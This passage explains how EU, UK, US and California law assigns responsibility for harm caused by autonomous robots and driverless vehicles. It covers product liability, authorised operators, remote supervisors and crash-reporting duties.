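The main laws in Europe, Britain and the United States mostly hold companies responsible for harm caused by driverless robots, though in different ways. The law is moving away from treating such a robot as a tool used by whoever is nearest.

| Law | Position in late 2026 | How it treats the robot |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Replaces the old rules on 20 January 2027 | A system whose maker must make it safe, with a supervisor for some mobile machines |
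| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | A product whose maker pays for harm from defects |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed in May 2024; full operation planned for the second half of 2027 | A system for which an authorised company or licensed operator answers |
| US federal vehicle law | In force | A product whose maker must report crashes and correct defects |
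| California vehicle law | Police notices to companies possible since 1 July 2026 | Once mainly a tool with an operator, now increasingly a system for which the company answers |

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers factory and warehouse robots, but not cars. Manufacturers must show that a machine is safe before they sell it, and an outside body must assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. For mobile machines that work autonomously, the regulation provides for a supervisor who can remotely stop or restart the machine or send it to a safe position. The machine must alert the supervisor to danger, which follows Bainbridge's advice to rely on alarms instead of constant attention. Because the supervisor doesn't steer, the machine is a system with a human safeguard rather than a tool that someone operates.

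To get compensation under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product, and a court judging whether a robot was defective can consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer can also remain liable for defects that its updates introduce. If a court finds a case too technically complex for the victim to prove in the normal way, it can presume a defect, which the manufacturer can then try to disprove.

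These rules would fill much of Matthias's gap where money is concerned. The owner of the robot that broke the vase wouldn't need to prove that an engineer could have predicted the movement. They would still have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a company wouldn't have to pay for every accident its robots cause.

Liability for a remote helper's mistake is less clear, because the directive covers products and not human services as such. Someone injured after the helper gave bad advice might argue that a safe car would have rejected it, or might sue the helper's employer for negligence under national law. The outcome could depend on whether the court sees the helper as part of the car's safety system or as a separate person who gave the car an instruction.

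The UK Act divides responsibility most clearly. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The company that gets a vehicle authorised is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle needs a person on board who can take over, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives while the self-driving feature is on, but must respond when it hands back control. Otherwise, a licensed operator oversees the journey. Under separate 2018 legislation, the insurer normally compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

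By this definition, a test driver such as Vasquez would probably still count as the driver, because her job was to watch and intervene immediately. A helper who only answers requests wouldn't, so the company would be mainly responsible for the journey.

In the United States, federal regulators set safety standards for vehicles and oversee recalls, while the states have traditionally licensed drivers and decided who pays for crashes. Federal regulators treat the software's driving as part of the product, so Waymo could recall its cars for how they drove near closed lanes. Since June 2021, a federal order has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and that regulators check whether each company had an adequate plan to monitor its operators'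 attention.

California's original 2012 law defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is there, the person who causes the technology to engage. This definition suits a tool better than a robotaxi, because it leaves unclear whether a passenger who taps "start ride" becomes the operator. The state has since moved towards holding the company responsible. Rules from 2018 require companies that test cars without a driver to maintain a link to a trained remote operator. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The freeway ban likewise applied to Waymo and not to any of its agents.

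Criminal responsibility remains harder to move up to the people who design a system. The UK Act makes it an offence for a company to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they need. Penalties are heavier if someone dies as a result, and individual managers can be liable too. These offences would cover a manager who hid evidence that operators were watching television, but not, by themselves, one who told the regulator everything and still put a single operator in each car.
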